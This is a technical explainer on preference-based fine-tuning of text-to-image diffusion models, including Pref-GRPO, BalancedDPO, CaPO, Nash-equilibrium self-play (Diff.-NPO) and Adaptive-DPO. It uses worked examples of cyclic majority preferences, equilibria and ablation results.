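That explanation is incomplete because the formula also rescales win rates. Suppose a scorer gives four images almost the same score, and the win rates come from comparing these scores.

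| Image | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.10 | +1.70 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 3.03 | −0.28 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 3.02 | −0.57 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 3.01 | −0.85 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Both sets of advantages have a standard deviation of 1, as they always do unless all the rewards are equal. If the scores were ten times as far apart, neither set would change. A group of nearly identical images therefore has as much influence on training as a group with large differences in quality, whether the rewards are scores or win rates.

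Win rates change how advantages are distributed within the group. In a group of eight, a single image with an extreme score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but if the win rates follow a ranking, the top image's advantage is always 1.53. An image that exploits a flaw in the scorer therefore gains less from an extreme score. This could explain why win rates reduce reward hacking, but Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation separately.

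### Where the gains come from

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt at each step. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a model that reasons before it answers. They tested the trained model on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts with one to five specific requirements each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial AI model, checks whether each image meets its prompt's requirements.

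The most informative result comes from the ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. It kept UnifiedReward as the scorer but turned its scores into win rates, with the higher-scoring image winning each pair.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
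| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Pref-GRPO beats the best model trained on scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, with the largest gains in text rendering (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04 points). Only 0.70 points of the overall lead appear when win rates replace scores, and the other 5.14 appear when the judge changes.

Win rates from ordinary scores also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. These win rates can't contain a cycle, because they come from one number per image, so the added stability comes from comparing images with each other, not from representing cyclic preferences.

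The remaining gain may come from UnifiedReward-Think judging prompts more accurately, since it is a different model from UnifiedReward. That is a simpler explanation than cycles, though cycles could in principle contribute. To test whether the pairwise format matters, one could fit a single score per image to the judge's verdicts and train on those scores. Wang and colleagues don't run this test or count the cycles in the verdicts.

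A test with noisy verdicts shows that the method tolerates random cycles. Wang and colleagues reversed each verdict with 10% probability, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. If the original verdicts follow a ranking, these reversals turn about 9% of triples into cycles, or about five of the 56 triples in a group of eight. Random reversals pull all win rates towards 0.5 but on average leave their order unchanged.

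The UniGenBench figures probably overstate the general improvement because the training prompts came from the same automated procedure as the benchmark's test prompts, although the two sets don't overlap. Pref-GRPO leads the best score-trained model by 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench. The paper's human study tested UniGenBench's evaluator, which agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 checks. The study did not measure which model's images people prefer.

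Comparing every pair takes longer than scoring every image, but the difference is manageable. With eight images per group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The number of requests matches one call per pair, so there is no second call with the order reversed to correct for any bias the judge has towards one position.

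### Scorers as voters

BalancedDPO applies a more familiar voting rule. It takes image pairs from Pick-a-Pic but replaces the human labels with the votes of four scorers: PickScore, HPS, an aesthetics scorer, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Scorer $k$ votes $s_k = 1$ if it scores the first image at least as high as the second, and $s_k = -1$ otherwise. The label is

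$$s = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_k s_k\Big)$$

and the pair then goes into the Diffusion-DPO loss with the winning image as the preferred one.

Each scorer gets one vote, regardless of the scale of its scores. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.105 for the aesthetics score and 0.013 for HPS, so adding the raw scores would let the aesthetics score decide most pairs.

However, a majority vote can create a cycle even when each scorer gives every image a single number. Suppose three scorers rank the images, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If each pair gets one label, the cycle is balanced, so the ideal policy is again the reference model.

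This weakens one of the arguments for the method. Adding the losses of two scorers who disagree about a pair makes the updates cancel, and Tamboli and colleagues present the vote as a way to avoid this. But in their formula two conflicting votes sum to zero, which also produces no update. With three or more scorers, a vote can settle each pair, but the updates can still cancel across pairs. In the cycle above, A's label against B pushes A up, and its label against C pushes A down by the same amount.

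Tamboli and colleagues also claim that the vote has two properties from social choice theory: it follows the majority on each pair, and its result for two options doesn't depend on any others (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Both are true of a single label if there is no tie. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can always rank three or more options while respecting unanimous preferences and independence, unless one voter dictates the result. Majority voting on pairs escapes this theorem only because its results need not form a ranking. The Diffusion-DPO loss then fits one score per image to all the labels, so the result for two images again depends on other images.

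Voting on each pair before training does help a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example without a cycle, the standard loss put B ahead of A, even though A was the Condorcet winner. If training used only the majority label for each pair, A would win both its comparisons and get the highest score. This requires labels for all three pairs, which scorers could supply with little compute. But BalancedDPO uses only the pairs already in Pick-a-Pic, which almost never include all three.

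With four scorers, ties are also possible. If the scorers voted independently and at random, 37.5% of pairs would split two to two. Real scorers agree more often than that, but it is unclear how the paper handles the remaining ties. Its formula gives them a label of zero, which means no update, while its text counts the second image as the winner unless a majority prefers the first.

### How much does the vote contribute?

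BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps of its 2,000-step training, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original generator. Tamboli and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how often the tuned model beat the original on Pick-a-Pic prompts, according to each scorer.

| Version | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetics |
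|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 70.7% | 57.2% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Vote only | 63.0% | 60.9% | 47.1% | 53.9% |
| Updated reference only | 82.5% | 62.3% | 46.1% | 43.4% |
| Both | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Compared with Diffusion-DPO, the vote alone improves two measures and worsens the other two. The large gains appear only when the reference model also changes. Tamboli and colleagues suggest that the vote keeps the moving reference from following a single scorer too far.

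The vote also outperforms other ways of combining the scorers. One alternative picks a scorer at random at each step, so pairs the scorers disagree on get mixed labels on average, much as they would if individual viewers were asked. A model trained this way beat the original 83.8% of the time on HPS but only 38.0% on aesthetics. Another alternative, standardising the scores before adding them, won 84.3% of the time on HPS and 62.2% on aesthetics.

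All these figures warrant caution. The four scorers that supplied the training labels also judged the results, using the best of five images for each prompt, and no people judged the images. The average scores hardly changed. PickScore, for example, rose from 0.1897 to 0.1899, although its standard deviation across the original model's images is 0.0086. A comparison model trained on PickScore's labels alone beat the original on PickScore just 43.8% of the time, which suggests that the training set-up did not reliably teach the policy the preferences in its labels.

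### Expected win rates: CaPO

CaPO, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, uses win rates without reinforcement learning. The reference model generates $N = 16$ images for each of 100,000 prompts, and a scorer gives each image a score $r$. CaPO then converts the scores into expected win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$R(x_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(x_i)-r(x_j)\big)$$

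An image's win rate is close to 1 if it scores far above the other 15 and close to 0 if it scores far below them. Converting a single scorer's scores to win rates never changes the order of the images, but it limits the effect of extreme scores and puts different scorers on a common scale.

The training loss asks the policy to reproduce the difference between two win rates. If $s(x)$ is the policy's gain over the reference model in denoising an image, multiplied by $\beta$ and a weight for the timestep, the loss for a pair is

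$$\Big(R(x^+)-R(x^-)-\big(s(x^+)-s(x^-)\big)\Big)^2$$

A pair of images with win rates of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore has a target margin of 0.8, while a pair with win rates of 0.55 and 0.50 has a target margin of only 0.05.

In the running example, a Bradley-Terry scorer fitted to all the votes would give A, B and C expected win rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the same as their average viewer support. If these win rates are the rewards, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model makes the images equally often, the ideal policy shows C 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. This is less extreme than the 93% for C under direct preference optimisation, but the order is the same and the cycle has disappeared.

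CaPO can also combine three scorers: MPS for general human preference, VQAscore for agreement with the prompt, and VILA for aesthetics. It averages their win rates to set the target margin but uses Pareto dominance to choose the training pairs. One image dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion. CaPO draws the positive image of each pair from the upper Pareto frontier, the set of images that no other image dominates. This set can include an image with win rates of 0.9 for aesthetics and 0.3 for prompt fit as well as an image with 0.6 for both. The negative image comes from the lower frontier, the set of images that dominate no others.

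The averages still determine the direction of training. A positive image that excels on just one criterion can have a lower average than the negative image. The target margin is then negative, and the loss favours the image labelled negative.

If the three scorers' rankings of A, B and C form a cycle, no image dominates another, so all three belong to both frontiers. Lee and colleagues remove images that are on both, which leaves no pair to train on. CaPO therefore skips this kind of conflict, while BalancedDPO turns it into three contradictory labels.

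Lee and colleagues tested CaPO on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL tuned with all three scorers beat the original 61.2% of the time on MPS, 54.6% on VQAscore and 79.2% on VILA. Diffusion-DPO trained on pairs chosen the same way reached 58.1% on MPS and 78.6% on VILA. Choosing pairs by the highest and lowest total win rate, instead of from the frontiers, left CaPO's MPS result at 61.2% but lowered its VILA result to 75.0%. CaPO raised the overall GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

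In a separate test with PickScore as the only scorer, CaPO raised SDXL's average PickScore to 22.83, compared with 22.71 for Diffusion-DPO trained on human labels. Diffusion-DPO trained on newly generated images reached 22.74, so most of CaPO's small advantage came from the method rather than the images.

The differences were much smaller with human raters than with the scorers. In a study with 200 prompts per comparison and five raters per pair, CaPO beat the original SDXL 54.5% of the time, the original Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 53.5% and Diffusion-DPO 52.0%. All three figures are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with counting each prompt once. If so, CaPO beat SDXL on 109 of 200 prompts, and two equally good models would produce a result at least that favourable to CaPO about one time in nine. If the figures are instead based on 1,000 separate judgments, the improvement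 over SDXL is clearer, but the lead over Diffusion-DPO could still be due to chance.

### A win rate depends on the other images

Unlike a single score, an image's win rate also depends on which images it competes against. If B and C are the only images in a group, B wins 60% of the votes. Adding A gives C an average support of 0.6 and B 0.5, so C moves ahead of B even though nobody's preference between them has changed.

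The proportion of each kind of image in the group also matters, as it does for the standard loss. Suppose a group of eight has six images like B, one like A and one like C, and voters split evenly between images of the same kind.

| Image | Average viewer support | Win rate from majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| B (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.14 |

A does best because it beats the six images like B. The majority verdicts gave no signal when there was one image of each kind, but now they strongly favour A.

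This matters most for Pref-GRPO, because the competitors come from the policy itself. A policy that mostly makes images like B learns to make more like A, then more like C, then more like B again. Training can therefore oscillate, as it did in the earlier simulations of training in rounds. The oscillation would not show in the rewards, because the average win rate in every group is 0.5 regardless of image quality.

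CaPO avoids this problem by comparing images only with a fixed set from the reference model. But if viewers voted on a fixed set made up mostly of images like B, training would keep promoting A, even though 80% of viewers prefer C to A. Lee and colleagues note that using images generated in advance also often slows convergence, and leave to future work a version that uses new images from the policy itself.

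## What changes if training is treated as a game between policies?

When a policy is trained against its own outputs, each update changes the win rates that guided it. Nash learning from human feedback builds this dependence into the training objective by looking for a policy that no other policy can beat. Such a policy exists even when every image loses to some other image.

### The game and its equilibrium

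Munos and colleagues define the game for language models, but nothing in the definition depends on text. Two players each choose a policy. For a given prompt, each policy generates one image, and a randomly chosen viewer picks the better one. If the players choose policies $p$ and $q$, the first player's payoff is the probability of winning,

$$P(p \succ q \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;x'\sim q}\big(P(x \succ x' \mid c)\big)$$

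and the second player's payoff is one minus this. The payoffs depend only on how often viewers prefer one image to another, so the game needs no scores.

The goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \min_q P(p \succ q)$$

The two payoffs always add up to one, and the players could swap places without changing the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 therefore implies that the highest payoff a policy can guarantee against any opponent is exactly one-half. A policy that guarantees this payoff is a Nash equilibrium policy, and no other policy beats it in more than half of comparisons.

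Halpern and colleagues point out that, for one prompt and a fixed list of images, this policy is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier group without a cycle, it would always show A, the majority favourite, while the standard loss favoured B.

Adding exact copies of an image doesn't change the other images' chances in the lottery either. Four identical copies of B would share B's probability, whereas near-duplicates of B changed the winner under the standard loss. But Halpern and colleagues caution that the protection covers only exact copies, because arbitrarily small differences between the copies can still change the lottery.

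### The equilibrium for three images

In the running example (A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40 and C beats A 80–20), the equilibrium policy shows A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. As a check, the table shows how each image fares against this mixture.

| Image | Against A (20%) | Against B (60%) | Against C (20%) | Total win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.50 |
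| B | 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.50 |

No image wins more than half the time, and since every policy is some mixture of the three images, no policy does either.

In a cycle of three, each image's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the largest share, 60%, because C beats A by 60 points, while the other two margins are 20 points each. If C beat A by 40 points instead, B's share would fall to 50%, even though nobody's opinion of B against A or C had changed.

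Every policy ties with this equilibrium, including the ideal policy of the standard loss, which shows C 93% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A direct contest between the two would therefore show no difference, but contests against a third policy can. A policy that always shows B wins 59% of votes against the standard policy but only 50% against the equilibrium.

No other policy can beat the equilibrium, but always showing C would give more viewers their first choice (40% rather than 36%) and fewer their last (20% rather than 36%). Someone who cares about where images fall in viewers' rankings therefore has a reason to prefer C, even though a majority prefers B to C.

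Munos and colleagues favour the equilibrium because it is stable and keeps responses diverse. In their example, the combined preferences of three nearly equal groups form a cycle. Without a penalty for straying from the reference model, a policy that maximises a single score always produces the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it completely to another. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one-third, and a small change in group sizes shifts these probabilities only slightly.

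Practical methods also penalise both players for straying from the reference model, with a strength $\tau$:

$$J(p,q) = P(p \succ q) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \Vert p_{\text{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \Vert p_{\text{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. If the reference model makes the three images equally often, the equilibrium policy at $\tau = 0.01$ shows A 18% of the time, B 60% and C 22%. At $\tau = 0.1$, the shares are 17%, 44% and 39%. Under this stronger penalty, a policy that always shows B would narrowly beat the equilibrium policy, with 52% of votes.

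### Learning by playing against oneself

A short calculation gives the equilibrium for three images with known votes. A generator can make countless images, so training has to approach the equilibrium gradually, usually by self-play, in which the current policy is its own opponent.

Suppose the policy starts by showing the three images equally often. Against this policy, A wins with probability (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43, B with probability 0.50 and C with probability 0.57. These win rates rank the images in the same order as their Borda scores, so the first update favours C, even though C has only a 20% share in the equilibrium.

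A greedy learner would switch entirely to the image with the highest win rate. It would show only C, then only B, then only A, and go round the cycle forever. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use a gentler update for language models called online mirror descent. It improves the win rate against the current policy $p_s$ but charges for moving away from it:

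$$p_{s+1}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\tau/\eta}\; p_s(x)^{1-\tau/\eta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{P(x \succ p_s)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $P(x \succ p_s)$ is the win rate of image $x$ against the current policy. A larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. The first two factors anchor the new policy, one to the reference model and the other to the previous policy, and $\tau/\eta$ sets the balance between them.

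With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the shares in the running example develop as follows (rounded to whole percentages).

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| 2 | 17% | 37% | 47% |
| 3 | 15% | 42% | 44% |
| 4 | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Many | 17% | 44% | 39% |

After two updates, C is so common that B has the highest win rate, at 0.53 compared with 0.51 for C. By the fourth update, B has a larger share than C, and the shares then settle at the equilibrium of the penalised game. A method that stopped after one round would have learned little more than the Borda order.

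The anchor to the reference model makes the policy settle. If $\tau$ is zero and the step size stays fixed, every update in this example moves the policy further from the equilibrium, so the shares circle it in widening loops. Munos and colleagues note that standard methods often guarantee convergence only for the average of all the successive policies, which is inconvenient for large models because it requires storing every version. They prove that the latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium under their own algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same for theirs.

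Those proofs assume exact win rates, and their fastest guarantees need steps that shrink during training. With the schedule that Zhang and colleagues analyse, $\tau/\eta$ falls towards zero. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) add that a policy learning from its own outputs may explore too little, and show that its accumulated shortfall can grow exponentially with $1/\tau$. If the generator almost never makes images like B, voters have few chances to show that B beats C.

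### From the game to a diffusion loss

Hu, Bai and their co-authors adapted this approach to image generators in May 2026. Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO), uses the mirror-descent update above but, like Diffusion-DPO, works with whole denoising paths. They assume that viewers' preferences depend only on the final image, and they replace the penalty on finished images with the penalty on paths, which is at least as large.

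As in direct preference optimisation, the normalising constant cancels within a pair, so the new policy should satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_{s+1}(x)}{p_{s+1}(x')} - \frac{\tau}{\eta}\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x')} - \Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\eta}\Big)\log\frac{p_s(x)}{p_s(x')} = \frac{P(x\succ p_s) - P(x'\succ p_s)}{\eta}$$

In the first update of the running example, the right-hand side for C and A is (0.567 − 0.433)/0.2, or 0.67. The policy should therefore make C about 1.95 times as often as A, which matches the 45% and 23% in the table.

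Estimating these win rates accurately would take many comparisons. Diff.-NPO doesn't try to match the right-hand side. It takes one pair with a label and asks only that the left-hand side favour the winner, using the logistic function as Diffusion-DPO does. Let $g_t(x)$ again be the policy's improvement over the reference model in denoising an image, let $h_t(x)$ be its improvement over the previous policy, and write $\gamma$ for $\tau/\eta$. The loss is then

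$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\lambda(t)\big[\gamma\,(g_t(x^w)-g_t(x^l)) + (1-\gamma)\,(h_t(x^w)-h_t(x^l))\big]\Big)$$

For the training pair in the first section, the margin over the reference model was 0.014, and with $\beta T\lambda(t) = 100$ the implied probability of the viewer's choice was 80%. If the margin over the previous policy is only 0.004 and $\gamma = 1/2$, the combined margin is 0.009 and the implied probability is 71%. This pair therefore produces a larger gradient than it would under Diffusion-DPO, because part of the improvement over the reference model came from earlier updates.

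At $\gamma = 1$ the loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is pure self-play with no tie to the starting model. In between, it equals the Diffusion-DPO loss with a blend of the starting model and the previous policy as the reference.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The current policy generates eight images for each prompt, using only 10 denoising steps to save time.
2. Five scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, an aesthetics scorer and ImageReward) each rank the eight images.
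3. The program averages the five ranks of each image, then labels the image with the best average as the winner and the one with the worst average as the loser.
4. The loss above updates the policy on these pairs.
5. The program blends the old and new policies to form the policy for the next round. The old one's weight starts near zero and rises to at most one-half.

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL this way on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, without directly using its human choices. They kept $\gamma$ at 1/2 in the main experiments. Each batch contains 2,048 pairs and requires generating 16,384 images.

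### Similar names and earlier self-play

Diff.-NPO is easy to confuse with a method that has nothing to do with games. Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, use the letters for "negative preference optimization". They train a second model on reversed pairs, so that it learns what people dislike, and use it when generating images. Most diffusion models already make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it or with a negative prompt, and exaggerate the difference. Diffusion-NPO makes the negative prediction with the second model, which steers the result away from disliked images. Applied to a Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised ImageReward from 0.11 to as much as 0.35. Reversing every choice in a cycle only turns the cycle round, so this doesn't help a single score to represent it. (To add to the confusion, the pseudocode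 for Diff.-NPO carries the heading "Diffusion-NPO".)

Self-play for image generators is also older than Diff.-NPO. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN-Diffusion in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. It needs only one good image per prompt, and they used the winners from Pick-a-Pic. The model learns to favour those images over ones from its earlier version, so its target is a fixed set of images rather than success in a vote. SePPO, also from 2024, replaces the human-labelled losers in preference pairs with images from earlier versions of the model. Neither method compares policies by majority vote, so neither addresses preference cycles.

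### Results and ablations

Hu and colleagues compare each tuned model with its original on three sets of test prompts. The table shows win rates against the original, averaged across the five scorers that also supplied the training labels (a later section discusses this overlap).

| Model and test prompts | Online Diffusion-DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.84% | 78.49% |
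| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PartiPrompts | 71.14% | 72.64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 75.83% | 78.86% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.22% | 77.68% |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | 72.01% | 77.02% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | 75.22% | 77.33% |

Diff.-NPO leads in every case, by 1.5 to 5.0 points. It also beats the published versions of SPIN-Diffusion and SePPO, which average 71.72% and 75.62% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, though those models were trained on different labels.

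On all three sets of prompts, however, Diff.-NPO on SDXL does worse than online Diffusion-DPO on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. On PartiPrompts, it beats the original SDXL 85.0% of the time on aesthetics but only 45.8% of the time on CLIP.

Most of the improvement over ordinary Diffusion-DPO comes from fresh images and labels. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO trained on stored pairs beats the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 65% of the time, averaged over the five scorers. Online training raises this to 75%, and the second anchor adds less than four points. The online version also has an advantage because it trains on labels from the same scorers later used to evaluate it.

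An ablation varies the balance between the anchors for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| $\gamma$ (weight on the reference model) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online Diffusion-DPO) | 21.26 | 0.686 | 5.750 |
| 8/9 | 21.40 | 0.800 | 5.785 |
| 1/2 | 21.48 | 0.890 | 5.877 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 0.782 | 5.792 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 0.810 | 5.904 |

Equal weights do best overall. Hu and colleagues describe scores rising and then falling, but the figures are less regular. ImageReward is higher at 1/9 than at 1/3, and aesthetics peaks at 1/9. Munos and colleagues found something similar in experiments on text summaries, where models trained against a blend of their current and original versions did better than models trained only against themselves or only against the original.

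The gain may come partly from a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, which has little to do with games. Once the policy stops changing, its margin over the previous policy is zero, and only the first term of the loss remains. With $\gamma = 1/2$, this has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy can move twice as far from the reference model in log-probability. Both methods used $\beta = 5000$, so the comparison may favour Diff.-NPO for this reason. The result at $\gamma = 8/9$ is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because the penalty there is only a ninth weaker but ImageReward already shows 56% of its total gain. Running online Diffusion-DPO with several values of $\beta$ would show how much of the gain comes from the weaker penalty.

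The other ablation replaces the logistic loss with the squared error used by Zhang and colleagues, which pulls the left-hand side of the pairwise equation towards a fixed margin of $1/(2\eta)$ in favour of the winner. This change lowered the CLIP win rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 60.32% to 54.80%, and Hu and colleagues report a substantial drop in win rates overall.

Their explanation is convincing because the squared error reproduces the derived update only if each label is the choice of a randomly drawn voter. If 60% of voters prefer A to B, A must win in 60% of the labels and B in the rest, so that the labels average out to the size of the preference. Diff.-NPO always labels the image with the better average rank as the winner, so its labels don't average out this way.

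### Does it handle general preferences?

Hu and colleagues present Diff.-NPO as a method for general preferences, including circular ones, that avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption. They argue that it optimises the preference relation without first converting it into a reward. This is true of the game they start from, but the method itself gives each image in a batch a single number, an average rank, so the labels within a batch always follow a ranking. The logistic loss then treats each label exactly as a Bradley-Terry model would, with a blended reference. This loss is a workable substitute for the derived target, but it can match the direction of a preference without matching its size.

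Cycles can still influence training through the changing batches. An image's average rank among eight gives its average win rate against the other seven, with the five scorers as voters. Since the other seven come from the current policy, the labels estimate the order of the win rates that the mirror-descent update requires.

Suppose the five scorers disagree in the same proportions as the viewers in the running example, and each rates images of the same kind equally. If a batch has three images like A, three like B and two like C, the images like C have the best average rank and those like A the worst. If it has six like B and one each of the others, A has the best average rank and C the worst, so A is labelled the winner and C the loser, even though four of the five scorers prefer C to A. This labelling misstates the preference between A and C, but it is right for a game against a policy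 that mostly makes images like B.

These labels can even keep the policy at a mixture. If the policy could set each probability freely and had no anchor to the reference model, the training pressures on the three kinds of image would balance across all possible batches of eight when it produced A, B and C about 21%, 58% and 21% of the time, close to the true equilibrium of 20%, 60% and 20%. A single score can therefore respond to the cycle without representing it, provided that training refits the score against the current policy at every step.

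Online Diffusion-DPO with the same labels shares this property. The game-like behaviour comes from generating new competitors, and the second anchor mainly affects how the policy moves towards the point where it settles. So the advantage of Diff.-NPO over online Diffusion-DPO isn't evidence that it handles cycles better. Hu and colleagues also don't report how often disagreements among their five scorers form cycles. If the scorers mostly agree, the experiments barely test the claim.

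The choice of voters also limits which cycles can reach the training. Each scorer gives an image one number, so its own preferences can't form a cycle, and cycles can arise only between scorers. No scorer can therefore represent a person who judges by different criteria in different comparisons, as some of May's students did. Hu and colleagues list their reliance on five scorers as a limitation and suggest that a broader set may give a fuller signal. More scorers could represent more tastes, but averaging their ranks would still put every batch in a single order.

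Zhang and colleagues had kept the pairwise judge, a model that sees two responses at a time. They used it to pick the best and worst of eight responses in a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons. The judge's preferences can be cyclic, in which case the winner depends on the draw. They also tested a Bradley-Terry scorer in place of the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the version trained with the judge won 42.6% of comparisons with a strong reference model, and the version trained with the scorer won 37.6%. As with Pref-GRPO's judge, this difference could be due to cycles or to better individual verdicts.

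### A preference model with room for cycles

A pairwise judge has to run once for every pair of images, or 28 times for a batch of eight. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only one run per item and can still represent a cycle. It replaces the single score with a short list of numbers, a vector. In the simplest version each item has two numbers, $(u, v)$, and the log-odds that item 1 beats item 2 are

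$$s(1 \succ 2) = u_1 v_2 - v_1 u_2$$

Swapping the two items reverses the formula's sign, so their win rates always add up to one. If $v$ is 1 for every item, the formula becomes $u_1 - u_2$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. When $v$ can vary, the items no longer have to lie on a line.

Two numbers per image are enough to represent the preferences in the running example. If A is (1, 0), B is (0, 0.41) and C is (−1, −1.39), the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C, and 1.39 for C over A, which correspond to win rates of 60%, 60% and 80%.

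Vectors with more than two numbers consist of several such pairs, and the model adds up the pairs' contributions. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with enough pairs the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences among a fixed number of items. In the implementation described in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every vector has unit length, and the model learns to weight each pair according to the prompt. With unit-length vectors, one pair is too few for the running example, but two are enough. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also states that the model can represent cycles when the vectors have more than two numbers.

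The General Preference Model predicted preferences almost perfectly on test sets built to contain cycles, which shows that it can represent a cycle when the data contain one. The model serves as the judge, and the generator still needs a training method such as self-play to turn the predicted win rates into a policy. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* does this for language models by using the predicted preferences in iterative self-play.

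The idea would suit Diff.-NPO well. A version for images could process each of the eight candidates once and then supply all 28 win rates, including any that form a cycle. So far, the published work on the model concerns text, and it does not appear to have been applied to image generators. Work on judging images still tends to use a single score. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explicitly assumes the Bradley-Terry model. One reason it gives for scoring images separately is that a pairwise judge cannot rate an image on its own.

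## Should one model serve a single aggregate taste?

The cycle in the running example exists only in the group's combined votes. It would no longer matter if a generator showed each of the 100 viewers their first choice, which is A for 20 of them, B for 40 and C for 40. A generator without information about the viewer can do this for at most 40 of them, however it combines the votes.

Some researchers keep one model for everyone and treat unusual choices as faults in the training data. Others keep one model but give close calls less weight, or replace comparisons with separate likes and dislikes. A third group gives the model both the prompt and information about the viewer.

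### Minority labels as a fault in the data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, introduced Adaptive-DPO, a method for finding labels that depart from the consensus and reducing their weight. They divide these labels into errors and subjective divergences. Errors come from carelessness or misunderstanding, as when an annotator picks an image that is plainly worse in both quality and fit to the prompt. Subjective divergences are valid but uncommon preferences, including cultural differences and stylistic leanings. As an example of subjective divergence, they showed 25 people two Pick-a-Pic images of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset records as the loser.

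The case for giving both kinds less weight is that a shared generator has to learn from patterns common to many labels, and a label that contradicts those patterns makes the result worse for most users. To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of Pick-a-Pic's labels before training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. With the original labels, training raised the model's ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16. The score rose only to 0.00 with 20% of the labels reversed, and to −0.05 with 30% reversed.

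Adaptive-DPO looks for suspicious labels by using the model in training as a judge. Networks tend to learn the common pattern in their data before they learn the exceptions, so a label that the model still contradicts is probably unusual. The method keeps $M$ versions of the model, the current one and averages of earlier ones. For each pair, it calculates every version's margin $m_k$, which measures how far that version has come to favour the labelled winner. It then computes

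$$c = 1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\, m_k), \qquad u = c \cdot \text{var}(m_1,\dots,m_M)$$

where $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The value of $c$ is high when the versions reject the label, which is meant to catch errors. The variance is high when their margins differ widely, which is meant to catch preferences that the model finds hard to learn. The pair's weight in the loss is $1/(1+k_1u)$, with $k_1 = 10$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method also demands a larger margin on pairs with a low $u$, but this adds little.

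Zhang and colleagues call these two measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", although neither uses any information about annotators. If every version contradicts a label by the same margin, the variance is zero, so multiplying the measures leaves the label at full weight, even though it looks most like a plain error.

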